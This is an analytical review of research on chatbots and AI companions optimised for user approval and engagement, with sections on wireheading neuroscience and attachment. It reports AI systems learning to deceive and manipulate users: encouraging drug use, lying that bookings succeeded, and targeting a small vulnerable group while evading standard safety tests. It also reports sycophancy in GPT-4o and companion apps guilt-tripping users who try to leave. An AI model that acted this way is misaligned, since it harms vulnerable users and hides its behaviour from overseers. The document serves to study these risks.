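Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when users' approval is its reward. They took a small open model from Meta, which already had safety training, and rewarded it for a thumbs-up from users played by another language model. There were four kinds of simulated user: those who discussed a temptation, such as drugs or theft, in a therapy-style chat; those who tried to book tickets through a tool that failed; those who were undecided about doing something harmful; and those who asked about politics. Together they covered 28 settings and 128,000 opening situations. In each round the researchers collected conversations and trained the model on the ones with especially good and bad ratings. They repeated this with each new model until the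 ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged therapy users to take drugs or steal, and told people that their failed bookings had gone through. With undecided users, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and many more of them made that choice.

In this first experiment every therapy user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made most users sensible people who gave good ratings to good advice, and left a minority they called "gameable". Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm in those users while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

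The model could tell gameable users from others because each chat began with a description of the user. The descriptions of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. These users gave encouragement a thumbs-up, while others tended to give it a thumbs-down, so the model scored highest by giving each group the replies it rewarded. The effect persisted when other details, rather than hints of gullibility, distinguished the two groups. A companion app stores far more about its users than a few lines of description. If a small number of them reward clinging or flattery, something in that stored information will usually distinguish them.

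The researchers tried two safeguards. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harm, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of their trips instead. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to identify the model that had learned to target 2 percent of its users, because behaviour aimed at a few users is hard to detect in an average over all of them.

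The experiment offers only limited evidence about changed preferences. The therapy users wanted the drugs before the conversation began, so the model exploited an existing want. The undecided users are closer to a case of changed preferences, because the model affected what they chose, but the researchers call that part of the set-up unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Williams and colleagues blame their training method and expect better methods to make long-run manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but the experiment is much stronger evidence for the targeting of vulnerable users than for the ten-day investment in the worked example.

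Training on approval does not always make a model less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two open models write social media posts about news stories for 20 simulated readers. They trained each model on the posts that most readers preferred and on the readers' stated reasons. The first model's posts then beat those of its untrained version about 57.5 percent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The paper's abstract features this result. The second model's posts also became more popular, but its share of disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. The first model's increase is worrying, but opposite results from two models do not establish a general rule.

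### Rewarding a conversation for continuing

More recent work directly rewards a chatbot for keeping a conversation going. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology company Tencent, describes training a chatbot against a simulated user who can leave. The researchers built this user from 3.4 million conversations between 250,000 real players and the characters of an online game. Before each reply, the simulated user produces a marker for continuing or ending the conversation. The chatbot's immediate reward is 1 minus a figure based on the probability that the user will end the conversation. The researchers make the user steadily quicker to leave as training proceeds.

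The chatbot is also rewarded for what happens later in the conversation. The software tries several replies, simulates some further turns after each, and adds the average reward at the end of these simulations to the immediate reward. It simulates more turns early in a conversation, when a question about the user's interests might raise the reward many turns later. Peng and colleagues criticise older methods for ignoring these later effects, since a reply that pleases at once can leave nothing more to talk about. Their design makes a small version of the cultivating policy possible, because a reply that lowers the reward now can make up for it later.

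Peng and colleagues are aware of the danger, and list "forced conversation retention" among the tricks a chatbot could use to prolong a conversation without improving it. They assess conversation length together with coherence and user satisfaction. But the conversations in the game data average 8.4 turns, so the horizon is minutes rather than months. They also keep the simulated user fixed while training the chatbot. Its interest can rise or fall within a conversation, but it never returns a week later with different preferences. The study therefore doesn't test whether optimizing for engagement changes what users want, because its simulated user cannot change in lasting ways.

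*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes another way to train single replies for their longer-term effects. Software plays out conversations with a simulated user to find pairs of replies in which one leads to more engagement by the end, and the model learns to prefer that one. In emotional-support chats, engagement means that the user has fully expressed their feelings. In conversations about giving to charity, it is the size of the donation, up to two dollars. A high score on either measure could easily be good for someone, so the effect of an engagement reward depends on what the developers choose to call engagement. A reward based on users' reactions can even shorten conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model rewarded for "love" reactions began saying "bye" needlessly, because users tended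 to give those reactions at the end of a chat.

Chat logs give some idea of what a reward for long conversations might favour in a companion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of people whose chatbot use had become entangled with delusions. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after a message without it, even after accounting for how far into the conversation the message came. These users were unusual, and people may flirt because they already intend to keep talking. But if romantic talk does cause people to stay, an engagement reward would favour it even if nobody had intended to make a romantic product. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) hypothesises that jealous and possessive behaviour could arise in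 the same way.

### Simulated users are poor substitutes for people

Nearly all of these experiments use simulated users, who differ from people in relevant ways. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares real conversations with simulated ones. The models were more sycophantic than the people in real conversations, but less sycophantic than the simulated users, who became more sycophantic as the conversation went on. The simulated users also strongly sought a relationship from the start and kept doing so however the model responded, while the model gradually withdrew.

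Simulations may exaggerate the danger because their users are so easy to charm, but they could also understate it. If a simulated user is equally affectionate whatever the chatbot does, trying to win his affection earns the chatbot no extra reward, so training won't reinforce that behavior.

Simulated users also change too little. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) measures how much a person's topics of interest change from one day to the next, from 0 (the same topics) to 1 (entirely different topics). Over three months, real users averaged 0.63. Users from a well-known synthetic dataset averaged 0.17, and their interests tended to stay fixed and then jump. Daily changes of topic are much shallower than losing interest in dating, but simulated users who hardly vary from day to day are still bad subjects for research on how people change.

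Williams and colleagues answer that their result needs only a few real people to resemble the gameable users, since the model learned to find them even when they made up 2 percent of users. This is a good defense of the targeting result, but it doesn't show how much or how fast preferences would change. El and Zou checked one of their simulated results on people. For sales pitches, human judges chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. Each comparison was a single choice between two product descriptions, which is very different from using a companion for a year. Companies can test on real users instead of simulated ones, and the companion app Chai has done so with chatbots trained for engagement.

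### Users who burn out or leave

A company loses money when its users burn out, but engagement optimisation can still favour exhausting them if the burnout comes late in the measurement period or after it. Suppose the user of the cultivating policy sends 20 messages a day until day 60 and then quits for good. He has sent 1,080 messages by then, a total that ordinary conversation doesn't reach until day 108. A company that compares totals after 30 or 90 days would still choose cultivation. After a year, ordinary conversation would have produced 3,650 messages and cultivation only 1,080, so a company that waited that long would choose ordinary conversation. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about clickbait, whose drawbacks affect the score only if the time horizon is long enough. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

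Whether a company selects such a policy also depends on what it measures. Suppose that 40 percent of users dislike being cultivated and quit after the tenth day. Over 30 days, the policy still averages 320 messages for each person who started, against 300 for ordinary conversation. But only 60 percent of users remain at day 30, so if nobody leaves the ordinary version, a company that selects on retention will reject cultivation. Selecting on retention therefore guards against a companion that drives people away, but not against one that people cannot bring themselves to leave.

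When some users leave, it can also look as if the rest have changed when they haven't. In Krueger and colleagues' toy recommender, both the readership and the readers' interests narrowed. If the casual users of a companion app leave and the devoted ones stay, the average number of messages per active user rises even though nobody has become more devoted. A company can't distinguish this from a real change in preferences using its engagement figures unless it follows the same people over time, including those who left.

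The risk that users will burn out or leave limits only the harms that eventually reduce engagement, as exhaustion and annoyance usually do. Losing touch with friends may increase engagement, because it leaves a user with more free evenings and fewer people to spend them with.

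## What research on reward and attachment says about the comparison with wireheading

In the worked example, the cultivated user ends up sending 20 messages a day, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not he enjoys them. People who liken AI companions to wireheading usually assume that such a user enjoys the messages, and that the problem is that nothing real lies behind the pleasure. The comparison goes back to brain-stimulation experiments of the 1950s. Some leading reward researchers now doubt that those experiments produced much pleasure, which changes what the comparison would mean if it were right.

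### Rats that pressed a lever

In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, tried to place an electrode in a part of a rat's brain that controls sleep, but missed. He applied a mild current through the electrode whenever the rat entered one corner of its box. HedWeb's *James Olds*, an extract from his 1956 article, describes how the rat kept returning to that corner. By the second day he could lead it almost anywhere by rewarding each step with a pulse of current.

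Olds and Peter Milner announced the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). They also gave rats a lever that switched on the current. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a later account from Caltech, Olds writes that rats pressed eagerly for stimulation at between a quarter and a third of the points tested. Rates ranged from one press every ten seconds to more than two a second. Some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, according to a Macmillan textbook figure, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

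Olds then tested whether rats would choose the current over basic needs. Rats crossed a painful electrified grid to reach the lever, and put up with four times as much shock as a hungry rat would endure for food. In another experiment, rats had 45 minutes a day to eat, just enough to keep them healthy. When Olds offered them brain stimulation during that time, they almost stopped eating and would have starved if he had not stepped in. This closely resembles Niven's story about the man who starves with a wire in his head.

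The pressing could also stop quickly. When Olds turned off the current, his first lever-pressing rat tried about seven more times and went to sleep. A single free pulse started it pressing again. But stimulation could have lasting effects. Two seconds of it in the part of an enclosure that a rat liked least could change where the rat spent its time for up to seven days.

The idea of combining romance with brain stimulation is nearly as old as the experiments. In the Caltech article, Olds mentions a friend's novel in which a boy and a girl both have implanted stimulators, and one shyly suggests that they exchange pushbuttons. Olds found this funny and saw no danger in it, because he thought nobody would have their head drilled for fun.

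### Patients with a button

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, gave a few of his patients a button that electrically stimulated their brains. The best known is B-19, a depressed 24-year-old gay man whom Heath was also trying to make heterosexual. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath wrote that the stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth.

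Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, reread Heath's reports and were unconvinced that B-19 found the stimulation pleasant. Heath never quotes him as saying so. The stimulation made him want to press the button again and want sex more, but it did not satisfy him in place of sex. Heath had noticed something similar in two other patients. In the abstract of *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, he concludes that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

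A case from the 1980s is harder to explain as craving alone. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who found that an electrode implanted for chronic pain also produced erotic sensations, which her doctors called pleasurable. But the pleasure explains little of her behavior, as the long excerpts from the case report in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) show. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She sometimes begged someone to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back. In later years her use came with attacks of anxiety and almost complete inactivity.

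Modern implants have had stranger effects on some patients. In one group with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region central to reward, most could not tell whether the current was on. But one man suddenly remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he went the next day. A woman wanted to take up bowling again after 12 years. Their doctors reported no liking during stimulation. Another woman, with an electrode elsewhere in the brain, behaved as if she were in love with two neurologists when her doctors first switched it on. She later went on shopping binges and became convinced that her sons were plotting to get her money.

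Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may cause real pleasure, and that others relieve pain or distress. Olds, in his last publication, left open whether his rats had felt pleasure. The human evidence comes from a handful of patients, most of them ill and several described only by their doctors. It can't settle whether stimulation causes pleasure, but it does make it risky to treat frantic pressing as proof of intense pleasure.

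### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, developed the main explanation for this pattern. Berridge measured pleasure in rats by their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuits, produced pleasure. If so, a rat without dopamine should stop licking its lips at sugar.

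*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats in which researchers had destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant areas. The rats never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord. They still licked their lips as usual when someone put a sweet solution into their mouths, so they still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it.

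Berridge also tried the reverse, stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, one of the places where Olds's rats had worked hardest for current. The rats ate at least four times as much as normal but did not lick their lips more. If anything, they gaped at sweet food as though it were bitter. Pleasure seems to depend on much smaller sites. An opioid drug can double a rat's signs of liking in one spot of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, while raising dopamine there increases only wanting.

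Findings in people mostly agree. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still give normal ratings to sweet tastes. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), a review by Berridge, reports that a drug that produces surges of dopamine does not raise people's ratings of pleasure. Yet up to 45 percent of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, such as urges to gamble, shop or seek out pornography.

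In the most extreme case, researchers used a metal rod that gives rats a mildly painful shock. Rats normally avoid it after touching it once or twice. When researchers paired the rod with stimulation of the amygdala, another part of the reward circuit, rats climbed over a barrier to get back to it and touched it again and again, even though the shocks still hurt.

Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this work. In it, repeated drug use makes the wanting system of some people overreact to reminders of the drug, and the change can last for years after they stop. This can happen without a loss of pleasure. Among people who developed a drinking problem over ten years, wanting alcohol rose while liking it stayed high. The theory does not apply to many users, since only 25 to 40 percent of those who try heroin become addicted. Robinson and Berridge conclude that their own theory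 has held up well, but some other researchers put more weight on escaping withdrawal or on habit.

If wireheading electrodes gave pure pleasure, the objection to a companion that worked the same way would be that the user's happiness was hollow, and whether that is a harm is a difficult philosophical question. If the electrodes mostly gave craving, the user of such a companion would not even be happy, and almost anyone would call that a harm. A commenter on *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, a LessWrong post, connects the distinction between pleasure and craving to an earlier essay, "Are Wireheads Happy?"

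Engagement metrics such as messages sent and days active show that a user keeps coming back, which is closer to wanting than to liking. A company that optimises for them could therefore produce a companion that people crave more than they enjoy, without seeing a problem in its figures. To detect this, researchers have to ask users about enjoyment and urge separately, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did in a British trial with chatbot users.

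Asking people how much they want something may not capture all of their wanting. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A companion app user could be just as unreliable about why he opened the app, so usage records are a useful check on what he says.

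### Exaggerated cues and uncertain rewards

A superstimulus works through the senses, which an electrode bypasses. Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow beak, and the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen tested whether the patch's presence, colour and position affected the pecking. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) later repeated that study in *Tinbergen revisited*. Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck also found that chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near its tip than at a parent's beak. The rod looks little like a gull, so a few exaggerated features seem to be enough to trigger pecking. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends made about 200 fake eggs, some square and some gigantic, and swapped them for real ones in a gull colony (University of Groningen, *Baerends' eggs*).

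In a companion, those features would be quick replies, remembered details and undivided attention, which software can supply at almost no cost. But Tinbergen's experiments compared responses to a dummy with responses to the real thing, so to call a companion a superstimulus in the same sense, researchers would have to show that its cues draw a stronger response than a person's do. Gull chicks also adjust their pecking quickly with experience, and adults who have been in love have far more experience to draw on.

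Gambling suggests that making a reward unpredictable can also strengthen wanting. Rats are more strongly attracted to a signal that food follows half the time than to one that food always follows. Robinson and Berridge report that uncertainty also makes reward circuits more reactive, in ways that resemble the effects of repeated drug use. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (2014) links wanting to the anticipation of a gamble's outcome and liking to the outcome itself, so a slot machine can keep someone playing even when they mostly lose.

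A companion that answers warmly every time lacks the unpredictable rewards of a slot machine. Someone waiting to hear back after a first date faces much more uncertainty. An app could add some, for example by sending a picture at unexpected times. The animal research makes it plausible that this would work but doesn't show the effect in conversation.

A companion's constant availability may matter more. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight but start to want a cigarette as landing approaches. Craving seems to depend partly on whether the thing craved is available, and a companion on a phone nearly always is.

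### Companions as attachment figures

Psychologists who study close relationships have a different explanation for why people return to a companion. John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. According to the theory, humans have an innate system that makes them seek out someone reliable when they are distressed. Later researchers extended it to adults, and even to attachments to pets and objects. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas (2026) argues that companion users show all four established markers of attachment.

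People stay close to an attachment figure. In interviews, 14 Replika users said they talked to it daily, for minutes to hours, and some kept it open while they worked. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked it below every human relationship. Surveys of current users leave out people who tried an app and felt nothing, so these figures are weak evidence of how often attachment forms. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (2026), a survey in China, found that frequent users were more attached, but frequent use could cause attachment or result from it.

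Losing an attachment figure causes separation distress. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, users' Reddit posts became sadder, and many users wanted their old partner back. Users also expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, car or game character, though less than a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by the loss, which suggests they had something closer to grief in mind.

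An attachment figure is also a safe haven, someone to turn to for comfort. The experiments that De Freitas reviews suggest that AI companions can partly fill this role. Talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another study, texting every day with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In these studies, companions were not a superstimulus for comfort, because they did no better than strangers.

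Finally, a good attachment figure provides a secure base, which gives a person the confidence to go off and do other things. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for this marker is the most tentative. In a six-week study, students with a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university, and in one survey 18 percent of American teenagers had used a companion to practise social skills. Other studies suggest that companions replace human company. This marker matters most for the comparison with wireheading, because a wirehead never leaves the wire to do anything else. It is also the marker that optimising for engagement would be least likely to reward.

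De Freitas goes further and calls companions "hyper attachment objects". He compares them with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features that should strengthen attachment or the urge to give care, and finds that only companions have all seven. Like people, they respond to what users say, seem to understand it and affirm their feelings, but they are also always available and seem not to judge. The comparison explains why the bond might be unusually strong, but it depends on which features are included. A list with touch, shared friends or practical help would strongly favour people. Counting features also doesn't measure the strength of a bond, and companions ranked below pets in the mourning study, which is some evidence against the claim.

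De Freitas's most original point is that companions can also set off a second system, the urge to care for and protect others who seem distressed, by acting hurt or needy. An audit of five companion apps found that all of them used emotional pressure on users who tried to leave. A user who closes the app then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons a partner who seems to need them. De Freitas predicts that such pressure will work better on users who are more attached, and that guilt and a sense of responsibility help to explain why some users withdraw from other people. Both predictions are testable, but neither has much direct evidence yet.

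### Where the comparison breaks down

A man may stay up with his AI companion, though tired and bored, because it sounds lonely and leaving would feel unkind. Wireheading, or pressing a lever for pleasure, is a poor model for this motive because his concern is for the companion rather than his own feelings, even if the companion cannot suffer as he imagines.

The companion also reaches his brain through words that he has to understand, but this makes less difference than it may seem to, because words can strongly affect reward circuits. *Six types of loves differentially recruit reward and social cognition brain areas* (2024) describes an experiment that used short stories to evoke feelings of love during brain scans. Love for close people activated the reward system more than love for strangers, pets or nature. But since love for a husband or a daughter also activates reward circuits, that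 activity can't show that a relationship is a form of wireheading. Berridge and Kringelbach report that pleasures as different as food, music and seeing a loved one produce strikingly similar patterns of brain activity.

It would still help to study companion users directly, for example to test whether the app's icon affects them as a drug cue affects an addict. A limited search of the medical literature found no brain-imaging studies of companion users. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (2026) describes research on romantic chatbots as at an early stage and reliant on observational data. Claims that a companion floods the brain with dopamine are therefore guesses, and even a proven dopamine surge would be better evidence of wanting than of pleasure. Researchers also disagree about whether heavy use of companions is an addiction.

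Most natural pleasures fade with repetition, whereas some of Olds's rats kept pressing the lever for 24 hours. Love seems to change too. Fujisaki, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced neural specificity for a romantic partner in the nucleus accumbens*, scanned 47 men while they anticipated approval from their partner or from friends, and found that the response specific to the partner was weaker in longer relationships. People can also tire of an AI companion, since companies would have little reason to track retention if nobody left. How quickly romantic users tire is unclear, and Berridge's work suggests that users may keep wanting a companion after their enjoyment of it has faded.

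The two cases differ more sharply in the response to loss. Olds's rat soon went to sleep when the current stopped. Replika users who lost a version of their partner longed for that particular one, much as Taylor in *Harbor Point* cared which character she was with. In this respect they are more like bereaved people than like the rat. Their attachment to a particular companion also gives whoever controls it a power over them that a maker of interchangeable electrodes would not have.

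Comfort is the hardest part to fit into the comparison, because the feeling is difficult to separate from the good itself. If a woman comes home frightened and half an hour with her companion calms her, she has gained one of the things people seek from a partner. In the companion, though, she does not have someone who could drive her to hospital or who would be worse off without her. How much that lack harms her depends on whether she still has other people who can fill those roles.

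## What happened when companies optimised chatbots on live users

Companies have used records of user activity, which mostly count messages and return visits, to decide how their chatbots should talk. A woman whose companion has just calmed her and a man who stays up because his companion sounds lonely may look much the same in these records. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest account by a companion company. The researchers worked at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Their chatbot is primitive by today's standards, but their method is simple and they tested it on real customers.

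### Chai's experiments

Chai started from GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. It trained the model further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made the replies bland. To learn which replies kept people interested, the researchers used the app's logs, since hiring people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive. They had 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. The logs recorded how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether they asked for a different reply, and any star rating they gave.

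With these logs they trained a reward model, a second and much smaller model that scores replies. In its basic version, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking. For a conversation with *N* replies, the label *y*ᵢ of the *i*th reply is

*y*ᵢ = 1 if *i* ≤ *N* − *K*, and *y*ᵢ = 0 if *i* > *N* − *K*.

Here *K* is the number of further messages the user must send for a reply to count as engaging. (The formula in the paper puts one reply in both groups, so this version follows the definition of *K* in the text.) If *K* is 2 and the conversation has ten replies, the first eight are labelled good and the last two bad. The label doesn't depend on what the reply said, so a reply is labelled good even if the user wrote twice more because it made him angry, and a reply that left him content is labelled bad if he then went to bed.

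Whenever a user wrote, Chai's chatbot produced four drafts, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. Chai did not use the scores to retrain the chatbot. Drawing sixteen drafts instead of four made conversations about 14 percent longer still, but took four times as much computation. Extra drafts can also slow the reply, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 percent.

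The main measure was mean conversation length, or MCL. For a set *D* of conversations, it is

MCL = (1/|*D*|) × Σ |*C*|,

where |*C*| is the number of exchanges in conversation *C*, |*D*| is the number of conversations, and the sum covers all of them. The researchers randomly assigned some users to the chatbot with the reward model and others to the same chatbot without it, and usually compared the averages after twelve hours.

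The paper's abstract gives an increase in conversation length of up to 70 percent, though the largest in its tables is 51 percent. Between 62,000 and 24 million rows of training data, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. With 24 million rows, conversations were about 50 percent longer, though some 14 points of that came from letting the reward model read more of each conversation. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. This gives an advantage to companies that already have many users, since training on more of their logs lengthens conversations more than using a larger reward model does.

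A longer test followed new users for thirty days, in groups of at least 10,000. It compared a chatbot that had no reward model with three whose reward models were each trained to predict something different.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
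| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best version would have kept 13. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way, so the last two versions may be equally good.

In the table, the methods that lengthened conversations most were not the ones that raised retention most, although the abstract presents the two gains as stages of the same success. Choosing replies by predicting whether the user would continue produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention about twice as much. A company that depends on subscriptions may therefore have less reason to prolong each chat than critics suppose. Because the chatbot was so clumsy, many of the drafts that the reward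 model discarded were probably just incoherent.

The measure of conversation length also leaves out the heaviest users, whose attachment would be of most interest here. On one day in October 2022, Chai recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 percent had more than 500, and about 500 conversations had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations would make the average unstable, so Irvine and colleagues reasonably counted only conversations of up to 100 messages.

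None of these experiments measured whether users were better off. The researchers assumed that people talk longer, and come back more, when they find the replies captivating. The closest they came to asking users' opinions was a star rating, which the app requested for 5 percent of replies. A reward model trained to predict the top rating of four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2 percent, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The model had little to learn from, since 84 percent of ratings were four stars, but the result might also mean that what keeps people talking differs from what they rate highly.

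Chai (now styled CHAI) has continued to optimise for engagement. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) reports a test of several small models used together, again judged by engagement and retention over thirty days. The company's *Applied Research* page lists "monetization and engagement" as the metrics that rise when its AI improves. CHAI says it now applies reinforcement learning to a base model with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as GPT-J, and is still seeing improvement after a tenfold increase in computing. Reinforcement learning is a stronger method than choosing among drafts because it changes the chatbot itself. In a July press release, CHAI (2026) reported revenue of over $100 million a year and a staff of around 15.

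### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind of training involved a general assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of truth or users' own interests. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days later.

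OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier chats seems to have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

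By OpenAI's account, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some of the results were merely silly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when a user asked in jest about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

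OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users, people seemed to like the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful and tried these on users. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH praised users and prolonged conversations too readily. OpenAI concedes that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that the company launched it anyway because users had responded well.

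This is the closest public match to the selection claim. A company compared variants, chose the one that brought people back, and got flattery, a trait it had told its own staff to avoid. But this is a single case, and the variants differed in several ways, including their ability at science and coding, so the flattery may not be what drew people back. Flattery can also make a chatbot pleasant without making anyone attached to it.

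OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on the Sunday night and restored an earlier version of the model over the next day or so. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its hands-on testers, and block launches over personality problems even when the A/B results look good.

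Restoring the earlier version fixed less than these accounts imply. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that it was also among the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. The company kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it.

GPT-4o's training also used an older source of user approval than thumbs. According to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. This did little for the model's scores in science or reasoning, but it raised the number of daily users, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make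 the model unsafe. So when OpenAI withdrew the April update, the model that remained had already been trained to win users' approval.

Former employees disagreed with OpenAI about how far the problem could be managed. Ryan Lowe, quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI says it has since limited the influence of user feedback on training. In December 2025, though, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. Two months earlier, an internal memo had set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and regards a returning user as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

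### Fifteen versions at Meta

Engineers at Meta ran into the same problem with thumbs ratings and worked out part of the cause. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The engineers found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore learns to score pleasantries highly. Users also tend not to give a thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, so the reward model undervalues such questions.

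*CharacterFlywheel* is unusually explicit that its purpose is to increase the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages during a test, and depth is the total engagement of those who engage at all. Meta trained its main reward model on comparisons in which trained annotators picked the more engaging reply. Two other reward models predicted whether a real user would answer within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. Because of the biases they had found, Nie and colleagues used these two models only to help choose training examples, not in reinforcement learning.

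Meta released eight versions between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, testing each for a week against its predecessor. Seven of them raised engagement, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. The exception was the twelfth version, which lowered depth by 2.9 percent even though the reward model rated its replies above its predecessor's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, well above the usual range. It had also begun to overuse emojis. The engineers concluded that they had pushed the model into replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and decided to keep the share of comparisons won by a new version below 65 percent in future.

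*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which describes the chatbot that learned to say goodbye needlessly, reports a similar limit in a live test. Giving predicted "love" reactions a moderate weight raised the number of love reactions by 9.7 percent. A heavy weight raised it by 28 percent but made the chatbot say goodbye needlessly. In both cases the engineers had a commercial reason to hold back, because over-trained chatbots irritate users, but that reason applies only to harms that reduce engagement.

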